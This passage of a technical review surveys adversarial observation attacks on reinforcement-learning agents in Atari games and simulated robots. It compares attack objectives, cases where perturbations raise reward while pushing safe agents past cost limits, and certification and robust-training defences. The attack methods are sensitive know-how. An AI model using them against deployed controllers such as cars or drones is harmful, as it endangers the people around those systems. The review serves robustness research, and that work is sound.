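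The difference was greater for a DQN agent in Space Invaders at ε = 0.012. The agent scored 509 without an attack and 217 under random noise. With ten steps per perturbation, MaxDiff lowered the score to 190, only slightly below the score under noise, while the imitation attack lowered it to zero in all five episodes.

More computation did not always make an attack stronger. Against that DQN agent, going from one step to ten raised the agent's score from 80 to 172 under MinBest and from 111 to 190 under MaxDiff. Ten steps also weakened the imitation attack on an A2C agent in Qbert, where the score rose from 47 to 301. The extra steps could be improving an objective that has little to do with the return, but that can't fully explain the Qbert result.

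### Can the two objectives coincide?

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues that for an optimal policy, an attacker can lower the expected return at each step by looking only at the action probabilities. The argument covers policies that must keep a certain amount of randomness, in the sense that their entropy may not fall below a set level. The best such policy gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

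$$\pi(a\mid s)=Z_s\,e^{Q^\pi(s,a)/\mu_s}$$

Here $Z_s$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\mu_s$ is a positive number that is larger when the policy has to be more random. Taking logarithms turns each action value into $\mu_s\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a constant that is the same for all actions. The expected action value under a perturbed observation $\hat s$ is then

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)=\mu_s\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\log\pi(a\mid s)+\text{constant}$$

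Minimising the left side is the same as minimising the sum on the right, which is the negative of the cross entropy between the perturbed and the original policy. The attacker should therefore maximise this cross entropy. In practice, this pushes the agent towards actions it would almost never take. If the assumptions hold, the attacker gets the same result as MinQ without knowing any action values.

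The derivation is correct, but a trained network may not satisfy the first assumption. With three or more actions, the exponential relation fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' values. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the gap in value between the first and second actions must be about the same as the gap between the second and third. Training does little to make the ratio between the probabilities of two rare actions accurate. If the second action loses the ball and the third is harmless, the cross-entropy attack pushes the agent towards the harmless one.

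The other assumption is that the attack stops after the current step, because the action values are those of the unattacked policy. Wang acknowledges that the attack is greedy and chose this design because attackers usually can't train in the agent's environment. In Qiaoben and colleagues' grid world, even an attacker with exact action values would push the agent down at the gateway. Wang's theorem therefore shows when a policy-based attack matches a myopic attack on the return, but not that either is the strongest attack.

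Wang tested the idea on PPO agents with perturbations of at most 4 grey levels, averaging over 2,500 episodes.

| Attack | Space Invaders | Boxing | Carnival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,836 | 99.4 | 4,387 |
| Random noise | 2,846 | 98.7 | 4,389 |
| Reduce the probability of the preferred action | 133 | 11.2 | 766 |
| Push towards the least preferred action | 68 | −8.9 | 524 |
| Maximise the cross entropy | 63 | −5.7 | 542 |

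The cross-entropy attack was the strongest in Space Invaders, but pushing the agent towards its least preferred action did more damage in the other two games. Both attacks did more damage than the attack on the preferred action in all three games, so actions to which the agents gave low probability seem to be harmful. The test does not confirm the theorem, because Wang also picked the least preferred action by its probability. None of the attacks used action values, so the results can't show whether cross entropy is an accurate substitute for them.

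At this size, even the weakest of the three designed attacks cut the Space Invaders score by over 95%. The choice of objective mattered much less than in Sun and colleagues' tests with tiny perturbations.

### Scores that survive a weak attack

At ε = 0.001, Sun and colleagues' Boxing agent scored 95 under MaxDiff but 19 under PA-AD, so a tester who tried only MaxDiff might have called the agent robust to perturbations of that size. The same can happen with agents trained for robustness. At ε = 3/255, one such agent in RoadRunner kept its full score of about 39,000 under MinQ but scored 1,366 under PA-AD.

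A badly trained attacker can make an agent look more robust than it is. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with 216 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, against a two-legged walking robot with ε = 0.05. The robot's return was 4,472 without an attack, and with most combinations it still earned between 4,000 and 4,500. Only one combination brought it below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the combinations for PA-AD. A tester who had trained a single SA-RL attacker would probably have concluded that perturbations of this size were nearly harmless.

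PA-AD is not always the strongest attack in practice. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a DQN agent that scored 356 in Breakout without an attack. Its score fell to 46 under PA-AD, 34 under plain FGSM and 6.6 under the paper's new method, which uses the history of the episode to generate each perturbation. The experiment limited perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, but the new method's training also favours small perturbations, so the attacks may not have been exactly equal in size.

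He and colleagues say PA-AD did worse because it treats each perturbation independently of the earlier ones. But by Zhang and colleagues' equation, the strongest attack on a fixed policy can be chosen from the current state alone, as long as earlier perturbations don't remain in the agent's input. Another possible explanation is that PA-AD's director had not learned well enough. In that case, the score of 46 would depend as much on the attacker's training as on the agent's robustness.

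## Experiments in which the score holds or rises

The attackers in the experiments so far wanted the agent to fail. The perturbations within a given ε also include some that don't change the agent's score and, if the agent plays imperfectly, some that raise it. Several groups have found such perturbations, sometimes deliberately and sometimes while trying to lower the score.

### Steering a weak agent with a stronger one

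Hussenot and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to try to improve the play of DQN agents. At each step, they found the action that a trained Rainbow agent, usually the better player, would choose in the same position. They then perturbed the newest frame to push the DQN agent towards that action, without changing the agent's weights.

In Space Invaders and HERO, an ε of about 1.5 grey levels out of 255 brought the DQN agent close to Rainbow's average score. In Air Raid, 0.5 was enough. An untargeted attack with an ε of 0.2 had generally reduced DQN agents to random play in these games. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 1.5 grey levels can therefore either ruin the agent's play or greatly improve it, so ε doesn't determine whether the return falls or rises.

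The same experiment was also run on an untrained network with random weights. The table shows the approximate ε, in grey levels, at which each agent reached a given score.

| Game | Trained DQN to Rainbow's level | Untrained network to DQN's level | Untrained network to Rainbow's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| HERO | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Air Raid | 0.5 | not given | above 3 |

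The untrained network had no skill, so its score came entirely from Rainbow's decisions, which the perturbations made it carry out. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) say in *CopyCAT*, a revised account of this work, that they used the return to check whether the attacked agent behaved like the policy they wanted it to follow, not to show that attacks can improve DQN. An attacker could instead choose a policy with another goal, such as driving a car to a different destination.

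In the workshop paper on the same work, Hussenot and colleagues argue that, at these perturbation sizes, for every frame and every action, some observation within ε of the frame makes the agent take that action. If this were strictly true, an attacker could make the agent follow any policy, and its return could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible. But some of the targeted attacks failed.

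### How many actions have to match

Hussenot and colleagues plotted the return of each attacked episode against the share of steps at which the DQN agent took Rainbow's preferred action. In Space Invaders and HERO, the best returns came from episodes in which more than 95% of the actions matched. The untrained network's score also rose with the share of matches, which reached about 90% when ε was large enough.

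Single-step FGSM could stop the agent from taking its preferred action, but it was usually too imprecise to reliably make the agent take a particular other action. In the *CopyCAT* experiments, targeted FGSM made the agent match Rainbow's choice of action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and never raised its score to Rainbow's. The paper's own method precomputes one mask for each action and adds the mask for the action Rainbow would choose. The agent's score stayed below Rainbow's with settings that matched about 85% of actions, but reached Rainbow's level with settings that matched more than 99%.

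Matching 85% of actions isn't enough, probably because some manoeuvres need many correct actions in a row. Suppose a manoeuvre, such as dodging a shot and returning fire, takes ten, and each action matches independently. The agent completes the manoeuvre about 20% of the time if 85% of its actions match, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. A failed attack can also produce an action that neither agent would have chosen. Harming an agent is much easier because a few errors at critical moments can be enough.

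These results require an agent with room to improve because, by the performance difference lemma, no perturbation can raise the expected return of an optimal policy. A DQN agent in Space Invaders is far from optimal, so many of its decisions have a better alternative. For the *CopyCAT* experiments, Hussenot and colleagues chose games in which Rainbow clearly outscored DQN. Their earlier paper reports helpful attacks in three of its four games but not in Pong, where an agent that already wins almost every point has little to gain.

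The flips need not all have a positive advantage under the DQN agent's policy. The first step of a manoeuvre may have a negative advantage because the agent would not be able to finish the manoeuvre if the attack stopped there. But the attack continues, and the later steps can more than make up for the loss.

### Noise that raises the score

Scores sometimes rise without help from a stronger player. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which introduced SA-RL, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested simulated robots trained with PPO. Some were also trained to keep their actions stable under perturbation. The table shows the mean returns of these robustly trained agents over 50 episodes, with standard deviations. The perturbations have an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, which is between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the robot. The critic attack uses the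 agent's own value estimates to look for harmful perturbations.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 ± 2 | 2,710 ± 801 | 3,789 ± 15 | 1,076 ± 791 |
| Walker | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,867 ± 39 | 4,875 ± 30 | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
| Ant | 4,292 ± 384 | 4,986 ± 452 | 4,805 ± 128 | 2,511 ± 1,117 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 ± 20 | 3,619 ± 18 | 3,589 ± 21 | 3,028 ± 23 |

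Noise raised Walker's return by 8% and Ant's by 16%. Chance variation between episodes can't explain these gains. The standard error of an average over 50 episodes is about a seventh of the standard deviation. For Walker, the standard error is 9 points without noise and 6 points with it, while the two averages differ by 380 points.

Chance may still have affected these results, because each row describes a single agent, the one with median robustness out of 21 that Zhang and colleagues trained, and another agent might react differently. The same noise lowered the returns of their ordinary PPO agents on all four robots, including Walker, where the return fell from 4,472 to 3,007. Chance alone is enough to explain much smaller gains, such as the ten-point rise under noise in Wang's Space Invaders test.

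Regularisation, the use of noise or penalties in training to stop a network from relying on accidental details, is unlikely to explain the rise in Walker's return, because Walker encountered this noise only after training. Its robust training may explain why the noise did little harm, but not why the return went up. A more likely reason is that robust training left Walker with a gait that was stable but not the fastest available, and the noise happened to shift it towards a better one. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents. Robust training did reduce performance in Ant, where the robustly trained agent's return without an attack was 4,292, compared with 5,687 for the ordinary agent.

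Training with noise also gives mixed results. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports results for PPO agents trained with parts of their observations randomly dropped. At the best of six noise rates for HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,106 ± 948, compared with 1,686 ± 653 for agents trained without noise. Each average covers ten random seeds, so the 420-point difference has a standard error of about 360. At the same noise rate, Hopper's average return fell from 1,470 ± 786 to 283 ± 408, a loss of more than four standard errors.

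*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Glossop and colleagues that even weak observation noise did far more harm during training than at evaluation. The paper's own tests with another algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic), support this, as mild noise during training greatly reduced the final performance of simulated robots on two difficult tasks. This evidence gives little reason to think that noisy observations generally improve agents.

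A higher score under noise does not mean that an agent is safe from other perturbations of the same size. The critic attack, which was meant to lower the return, raised it for three of the four robustly trained agents. One of these was the Walker agent, but at the same ε the SA-RL attack cut its return by about a third, and the PA-AD attack later cut it to 1,042.

### Earning more by breaking a rule

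A score can also rise because the agent has started to do something harmful that the reward doesn't count. Safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem by recording a second number at each step, the cost, which is positive when the agent breaks a safety rule and zero otherwise. Let $V_r$ be the expected total reward and $V_c$ the expected total cost. The agent should earn as much as it can while keeping its cost within a limit κ:

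$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy feasible if it keeps to the limit. The optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest reward. A tempting policy earns more than the optimal one. Take an invented delivery car with a cost limit of 5:

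| Driving style | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 0 |
| Brisk | 150 | 5 |
| Reckless | 190 | 40 |

Brisk driving is optimal, and reckless driving is tempting. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because if a policy earned 160 at a cost of 5 or less, it would be feasible and better than brisk driving, so brisk driving would not be optimal.

An attacker can make an optimal safe agent unsafe by maximising its reward, provided that ε is large enough for the reward to rise. Such an agent already earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any perturbation that raises its reward must also push its cost over the limit. This is consistent with the rule that attacks can't improve an optimal policy, because that rule applies to a policy that is optimal for reward alone, whereas the safe agent has given up some reward to stay within the limit.

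Liu, Guo and colleagues also prove that an optimal safe agent has no margin of safety if it may choose between whole policies at random at the start of an episode. Suppose the best safe policy earned 140 at a cost of 2. The agent could drive recklessly in a fraction α of its episodes, where

$$\alpha=\frac{5-2}{40-2}\approx 0.079$$

Its average cost would then be exactly 5, and its average reward would rise to about 144. So a policy with an average cost below the limit can't be optimal if a tempting policy exists, and any attack that raises an optimal agent's cost takes it over the limit.

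### Reward and cost under attack

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated robots trained with a safe version of PPO. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. Their maximum-reward attack, the opposite of MinQ, chooses the observation that leads to the action with the highest estimated reward value. The table gives averages over five agents with 50 episodes each, and ε is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

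| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

In the first four tasks, someone who monitored only the reward would have seen a slight or moderate improvement. In the last two, the attack failed to raise the reward but still made the agent less safe. One likely reason for this failure is that the attack, like MinQ, is myopic.

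An attack can also lower the return without making the agent much more dangerous. MaxDiff, which changes the policy as much as possible, reduced the reward effectively but did little to increase the cost. In the car's Circle task, it raised the cost less than random noise did. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent earning less reward may stay away from risky areas. Ranking attacks by lost return could therefore place an attack that leaves the agent relatively safe above one that makes it break the speed limit for most of the episode.

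### Perturbations linked over time

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied safe agents under perturbations that can't jump freely from one step to the next. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon_t,\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|$$

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The permitted change grows as the attack goes on, so the attacker can build up a consistent distortion, as a drifting sensor might. The attacker tries to lower the reward and raise the cost at the same time.

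Against an undefended agent that steers a ball through the Run task, this attack reduced the reward by only 7%, from 1,132 to 1,058, but raised the cost from 4.6 to 242. Even random noise raised the cost of an undefended car in the Run task from 0 to 54.5, while its reward barely changed, from 814 to 808. The linked attack raised the car's cost less, to 30.8, but reduced its reward much more, to 684.

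Xu and colleagues also trained agents to withstand linked perturbations. In all four tasks, these agents scored higher under the linked attack than without it.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, linked attack | Cost, linked attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 669 | 709 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball, Run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, Circle | 161 | 177 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
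| Car, Run | 760 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Xu and colleagues explain that their agents play defensively, which loses some reward when there is no attack but helps under attack. The figures for the car in the Run task suggest that the agent was too cautious. If the cost limit is at least 0.2, the attacked policy is feasible and earns 18% more reward than the original, so the original can't have been optimal.

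The rise in reward also casts doubt on the attack, which was meant to reduce the reward but increased it in all four tasks. An attack without the linking rule, aimed only at raising the cost, did more harm to safety in every task. The results of the linked attack therefore don't establish the worst case for these agents, although Xu and colleagues present it as a worst-case attack.

### What the return leaves out

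*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a car in a driving simulator that incurs a cost for each step above 10 km/h. The return fell 4%, from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest ε tested, while the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

Their results for a drone in a Run task are even more misleading if one looks only at the return. Without an attack, the drone's return was 1,137. Under attack, it rose from 829 to 964 as ε increased from 0.05 to 0.2, so the larger perturbation appears to do less damage. But the cost rose from 9 to 256 over the same range.

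Return is still a better measure of damage than perturbation size, because it depends on what the agent did. But it includes only the consequences that the designers built into the reward. The score in Pong covers everything that matters in the game, but a robot or a car can do harm that its reward ignores, so testers also need to measure that harm directly.

A margin of safety can reduce the cost an agent incurs when its observations are perturbed. Fan and colleagues tested cars that had learned to drive more slowly in the Run task, with returns of 721 to 794, about 7% to 15% below the faster car's 853. The slower cars incurred no cost at an ε of up to 0.1. At 0.2, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

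Total cost can also be misleading. In the driving simulator, collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add nothing to the cost, so Fan and colleagues recorded them separately. In another drone task, they found that the cost per step nearly tripled as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.2, while the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger values of ε, the total cost per episode fell because the drone had less time to break the rules.

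## Guarantees, training methods and benchmarks based on return

An agent that withstands every attack tried on it may still be vulnerable to a stronger one of the same size. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a given size. Some certificates concern the agent's actions and others its return, and an agent that fails a certificate for its actions can still pass one for its return.

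### Proving that an action cannot flip

One way to certify an action is to compute lower and upper bounds on the outputs of each layer of the network. Suppose every pixel may change by up to ε. A unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels can then change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which bounds its output from below and above. These bounds give the input ranges for the next layer, and the calculation continues until it reaches the action values. If the lower bound for the agent's preferred action is above the upper bound for every other action, no perturbation within ε can change which action the agent takes.

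*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this technique, called interval bound propagation, to train and test agents. The ranges are safe but can be much too wide, because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme at the same time, even though a single perturbation may not be able to do this. So an action without a certificate may still be impossible to flip.

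If a tester can certify every action in an episode, the return is guaranteed too, because the attacked agent takes the same actions in the same states. But if one action can't be certified, an attack could change it and take the agent into states that nobody has checked, so the proof no longer covers the rest of the episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object to action certificates for this reason in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In Pong, one frame without a certificate would remove the guarantee for the whole game, even if the ball was moving away at the time.

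### Proving that the return cannot fall below a level

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly and let individual actions change. They limit the attacker's total perturbation over an episode. If $\eta_t$ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\eta_t\|_2^2}\le B$$

The attacker can spread this budget evenly or save it for critical states. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by one grey level uses a budget of 0.33. Doing the same to 100 frames uses 3.3. Each frame counts once toward the budget, and its perturbation stays for as long as the frame remains in the agent's input.

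The defence, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number the agent observes, in both training and play. The proof concerns this noisy agent and starts from the probability p that it achieves some result, such as winning a round, when there is no attacker.

An attacker shifts the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, the agent receives much the same range of inputs as before, so a result that was very likely can't become very unlikely. This argument was already known from image classification, but an attacker in a game can adapt. It can learn something about the first noise sample from the agent's first action and use that to choose its second perturbation. The combined inputs over an episode then no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian.

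To deal with this, Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, because at least one of the plans it might draw does as much harm as the random mixture. They then work backwards from the last perturbed step and show that the attacker can merge its last two perturbations into one of the same combined length without changing the worst-case probability. This works because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the shift matters. Repeating this merge moves the whole budget into a single number in the first observation.

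What remains is a one-dimensional problem. In the worst case, the agent succeeds exactly when the noise on that number stays below a threshold. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The threshold is then $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and a shift of B lowers the probability of success to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

No attack within the budget can push the probability below this level. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical agents that play one round of Pong.

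| Total perturbation B | Guarantee if the noisy agent wins 99% of rounds | Guarantee if it wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 96.6% | 78.3% |
| σ | 90.8% | 61.1% |
| 2σ | 62.8% | 23.6% |
| 3σ | 25.0% | 4.3% |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the game harder to play. At B = 2σ, the first agent's guaranteed win rate is 62.8%. If doubling the noise reduced its unattacked win rate to 90%, the guarantee for the same B would fall to 61.1%.

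When the score can take more than two values, the tester applies the formula to the probability of reaching each score and adds up the results. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point for each step, up to 200. If it keeps the pole balanced for all 200 steps in 99% of noisy episodes, its average score is guaranteed to be at least 181 at B = σ.

### What policy smoothing achieved in Pong

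Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on CartPole, Freeway and a task in which a car must climb a hill, as well as a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. They estimated the unattacked results from 10,000 episodes, so their certificates hold with 95% confidence. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under attack.

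Their version of the Atari games sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. They point out that without this randomness, an agent could be perfectly robust by memorising a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

They also attacked the smoothed agents, which did much better than the certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack too weak. They also constructed a one-step game in which the attacker reaches the bound exactly, so the formula can't be improved without assumptions about the game.

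The certificate was too weak to be useful in the full game of Pong. The formula also covers games in which one perturbation affects all future rewards, so it doesn't take into account that a Pong agent can recover when a new serve follows a lost point. If an attacker uses a budget of σ/2 in a single round, an agent that wins 99% of the time without an attack is guaranteed to win at least 96.6% of the time. Using the same amount in each of 21 rounds takes a total budget of √21 × σ/2, or about 2.3σ. With that budget, a result that has a 99% probability without an attack is guaranteed a probability of only 51%.

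### A framework with both kinds of certificate

CROP, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, certifies both actions and return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CROP's three methods.

For actions, CROP averages the agent's action values over many noisy copies of the observation and compares the two highest averages. The smoothing formula limits how far each average can move. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the highest and second-highest averages. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r can't change their order as long as

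$$r<\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the action is certified not to change under perturbations of up to about 0.25σ, but with 0.51 and 0.49 the limit falls to 0.025σ. Action certificates of this kind are therefore weakest when two actions are almost equally good, but switching between those actions also loses the least return if the value estimates are accurate.

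CROP can sample whole noisy episodes and calculate a statistical lower bound on the return, much as Kumar and colleagues do. Its other method is a search that lists every action a perturbation within ε might cause at each step, follows each possibility, and keeps the lowest total reward. According to Li and colleagues, this gives tighter bounds that do not depend on sampling. But the search can become very large, since two possible actions at each of 30 steps give about a billion sequences.

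### Guarantees that account for risk

An average return can hide a serious risk. An agent that always earns 1 point has the same average as one that earns 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Li and colleagues certify a quantity that penalises this variation:

$$U=\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

For small β, U is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. With β = −1, U is 1 for the steady agent and about 0.57 for the variable one.

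The method, which extends the 2024 framework ReCePS, first bounds how much an attack can change the probabilities of different episodes. It then considers every set of probabilities within that bound, including some that no attack could produce, and finds the one with the lowest U. This larger problem is easier to solve because it reduces to optimising over two numbers using sampled episodes.

For perturbations with an ℓ1 norm of at most ε, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. In the test on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, σ was 0.05 and ε ranged up to 1. At ε = 0.2 the limit is already 0.95, so a result that was certain without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 5% under attack. The ℓ1 certificates must therefore be very weak for most of the tested range.

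The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that spreading the budget over later steps can't weaken their guarantee. The largest drop in probability that their formula allows is also 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. This suggests that Li and colleagues' ℓ1 limit holds for attacks on later steps too, although Li and colleagues assume this rather than prove it.

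In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine repair problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than agents trained only to maximize average return, especially when ε was large. This held even when the certificate covered only average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as training became more cautious, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell when β reached −0.8.

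The machine problem suggests why. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last of its ten stages of wear. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier. If it normally acts at stage 5 and a perturbation makes the machine look one stage newer, it acts at stage 6 and still pays 2. With the same perturbation, an agent that normally waits until stage 9 would act at stage 10 and pay 5. An agent that repairs almost new machines is safe from this error but pays for many unnecessary repairs.

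### Certified actions and greedy worst-case reward

Where a full certificate of return takes too much computation, testers need a simpler measure, such as the share of actions they can certify. Oikarinen and colleagues propose another, the greedy worst-case reward (GWC). At each step, the method uses the value ranges to list the actions an attacker might be able to cause, makes the agent take the one the agent ranks lowest, and continues from the resulting state. The GWC is the total reward. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the episode because the method follows only one sequence of actions.

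The table compares the two measures, averaged over 20 episodes, at an ε of one grey level. It also gives the score under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The robust DQN agents use Zhang and colleagues' training method, and the RADIAL agents use Oikarinen and colleagues' own.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | Certified actions | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, robust DQN | 21 | 21 | 100% | 21 |
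| Pong, RADIAL DQN | 21 | 21 | 89.4% | 21 |
| Pong, RADIAL A3C | 21 | 21 | 75.5% | 21 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 71.8% | 852 |
| RoadRunner, robust DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |

The RADIAL A3C agent in Pong has no certificate for about a quarter of its actions, yet it won every point when GWC replaced those actions with the worst ones on the list. The share of certified actions also does not show how an agent will perform under larger perturbations. The robust DQN agent in Pong had a certificate for every action at one grey level, but at five grey levels PGD reduced its score to −19.75, while the RADIAL agents still scored 21.

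PGD barely lowers the RoadRunner agent's return, but the agent's GWC is zero. The true worst case could lie anywhere between the two scores. GWC can be too low, because the value ranges may include actions that no perturbation can cause. It can also be too high, because it chooses each action greedily by the agent's own estimates and, like the myopic attack MinQ, may miss larger losses later in the episode.

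Oikarinen and colleagues checked GWC against an exhaustive search of all possible action sequences during the first 80 frames of Freeway. The two agreed at three of the five perturbation sizes. At the other two, GWC overestimated the worst-case reward in 3 of 40 episodes, so it is a useful estimate but not a guaranteed lower bound. The agreement is good, but an attacker has few opportunities to plan ahead in such a short stretch of Freeway.

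Korkmaz uses a simpler measure, the normalised loss of score:

$$\frac{\text{score without attack}-\text{score under attack}}{\text{score without attack}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

On this measure, a fall from 21 to 0 in Pong gives 0.5, and a fall to −21 gives 1. This makes games with different scoring systems easier to compare. The measure needs no value ranges, but it can understate the possible loss if the tester's attack is weak. Reaching 1 is also harder in Space Invaders than in Pong, where random play is almost enough.

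### Penalising only the flips that matter

RADIAL's training method for DQN agents takes account of the fact that some flips are harmless. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the value range of another action y overlaps with that of the chosen action a:

$$\sum_y D_y\cdot\max\left(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\right)$$

Here $D_y$ is the amount by which the network values a above y, or zero if it doesn't value a more highly, and $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the top and bottom of a range. Suppose the chosen action has a value of 5 and each range extends 1 either side of the action's value. An alternative with a value of 4.9 adds a penalty of only about 0.2, although its range overlaps heavily with that of the chosen action, while an alternative with a value of 3 adds a penalty of 2, although its range barely touches that of the chosen action.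 Training therefore concentrates on preventing the agent from switching to actions with much lower values.

This may explain how RADIAL's Pong agents kept their score under much larger perturbations despite having fewer certified actions than the robust DQN agent. The method still depends on the network's value estimates, so it could ignore a harmful change of action if the network wrongly gave the two actions equal values.

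### Attacks that keep the task solvable

Another way to train a robust agent is to attack it during training. A fixed perturbation size can be so large that the agent never succeeds and has nothing to learn from, or so small that it learns little about resisting attacks. In an example from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an agent on open ground can recover from a badly distorted observation, but the same distortion makes crossing a narrow bridge almost impossible.

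The paper's solution is to set a limit on lost return and let the perturbation size vary. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if, after any action in any state, an agent adapted to the attack can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

$Q_{\text{normal}}$ is the best achievable return without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable return under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of 68.

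The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. When the attack uses its full allowance, the agent should prefer a safer route only if the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1−α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α = 0.6, a detour that lowers the return by 10 points in normal conditions is worthwhile if it raises it by more than 15 in the worst case.

In practice, the best achievable returns are unknown, so a neural network estimates them for a slowly updated copy of the agent. At each step, the method tries 40 perturbation sizes and finds the largest one that should leave enough return. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that level, and uses an ordinary gradient attack to choose the direction. How reliably the method preserves reward therefore depends on how accurate the network's estimates are.

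The experiments used the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with perturbations limited in the ℓ2 norm. Agents trained with perturbations of one fixed size resisted attacks of that size but did poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range of attacks. The new method with α = 0.6 earned a higher return than either, both without an attack and at every attack size tested.

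These results cover only one robot and three training runs per setting. HalfCheetah episodes also don't end when the robot falls, so the robot has more chance to recover than an agent on the narrow bridge. A task with irreversible mistakes would test the idea better.

### Pessimism in training and in play

An agent can also protect itself by allowing for false observations. In pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a list of the true states that are consistent with what it has observed and done. It then picks the action with the highest worst-case value across that list. Suppose the agent could be in either of two places, where going right is worth 5 in one and −9 in the other, while going up is worth 3 or 2. The agent goes up because the worst case is then 2 rather than −9.

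The original method uses this rule both to choose actions and to calculate the values it learns. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know which use makes the agent robust. Their pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target method (PB-GT) follows the cautious rule while collecting training data under attack, but learns ordinary action values. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value for what it observes, so it chooses actions as fast as an ordinary Q-learning agent.

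They tested it on a 25-cell grid, on the continuous square with gold and bombs, where untargeted flips had barely lowered the return, and on CartPole, where the maximum score was 500.

| Test | Ordinary Q-learning | PB-GT | Pessimistic Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
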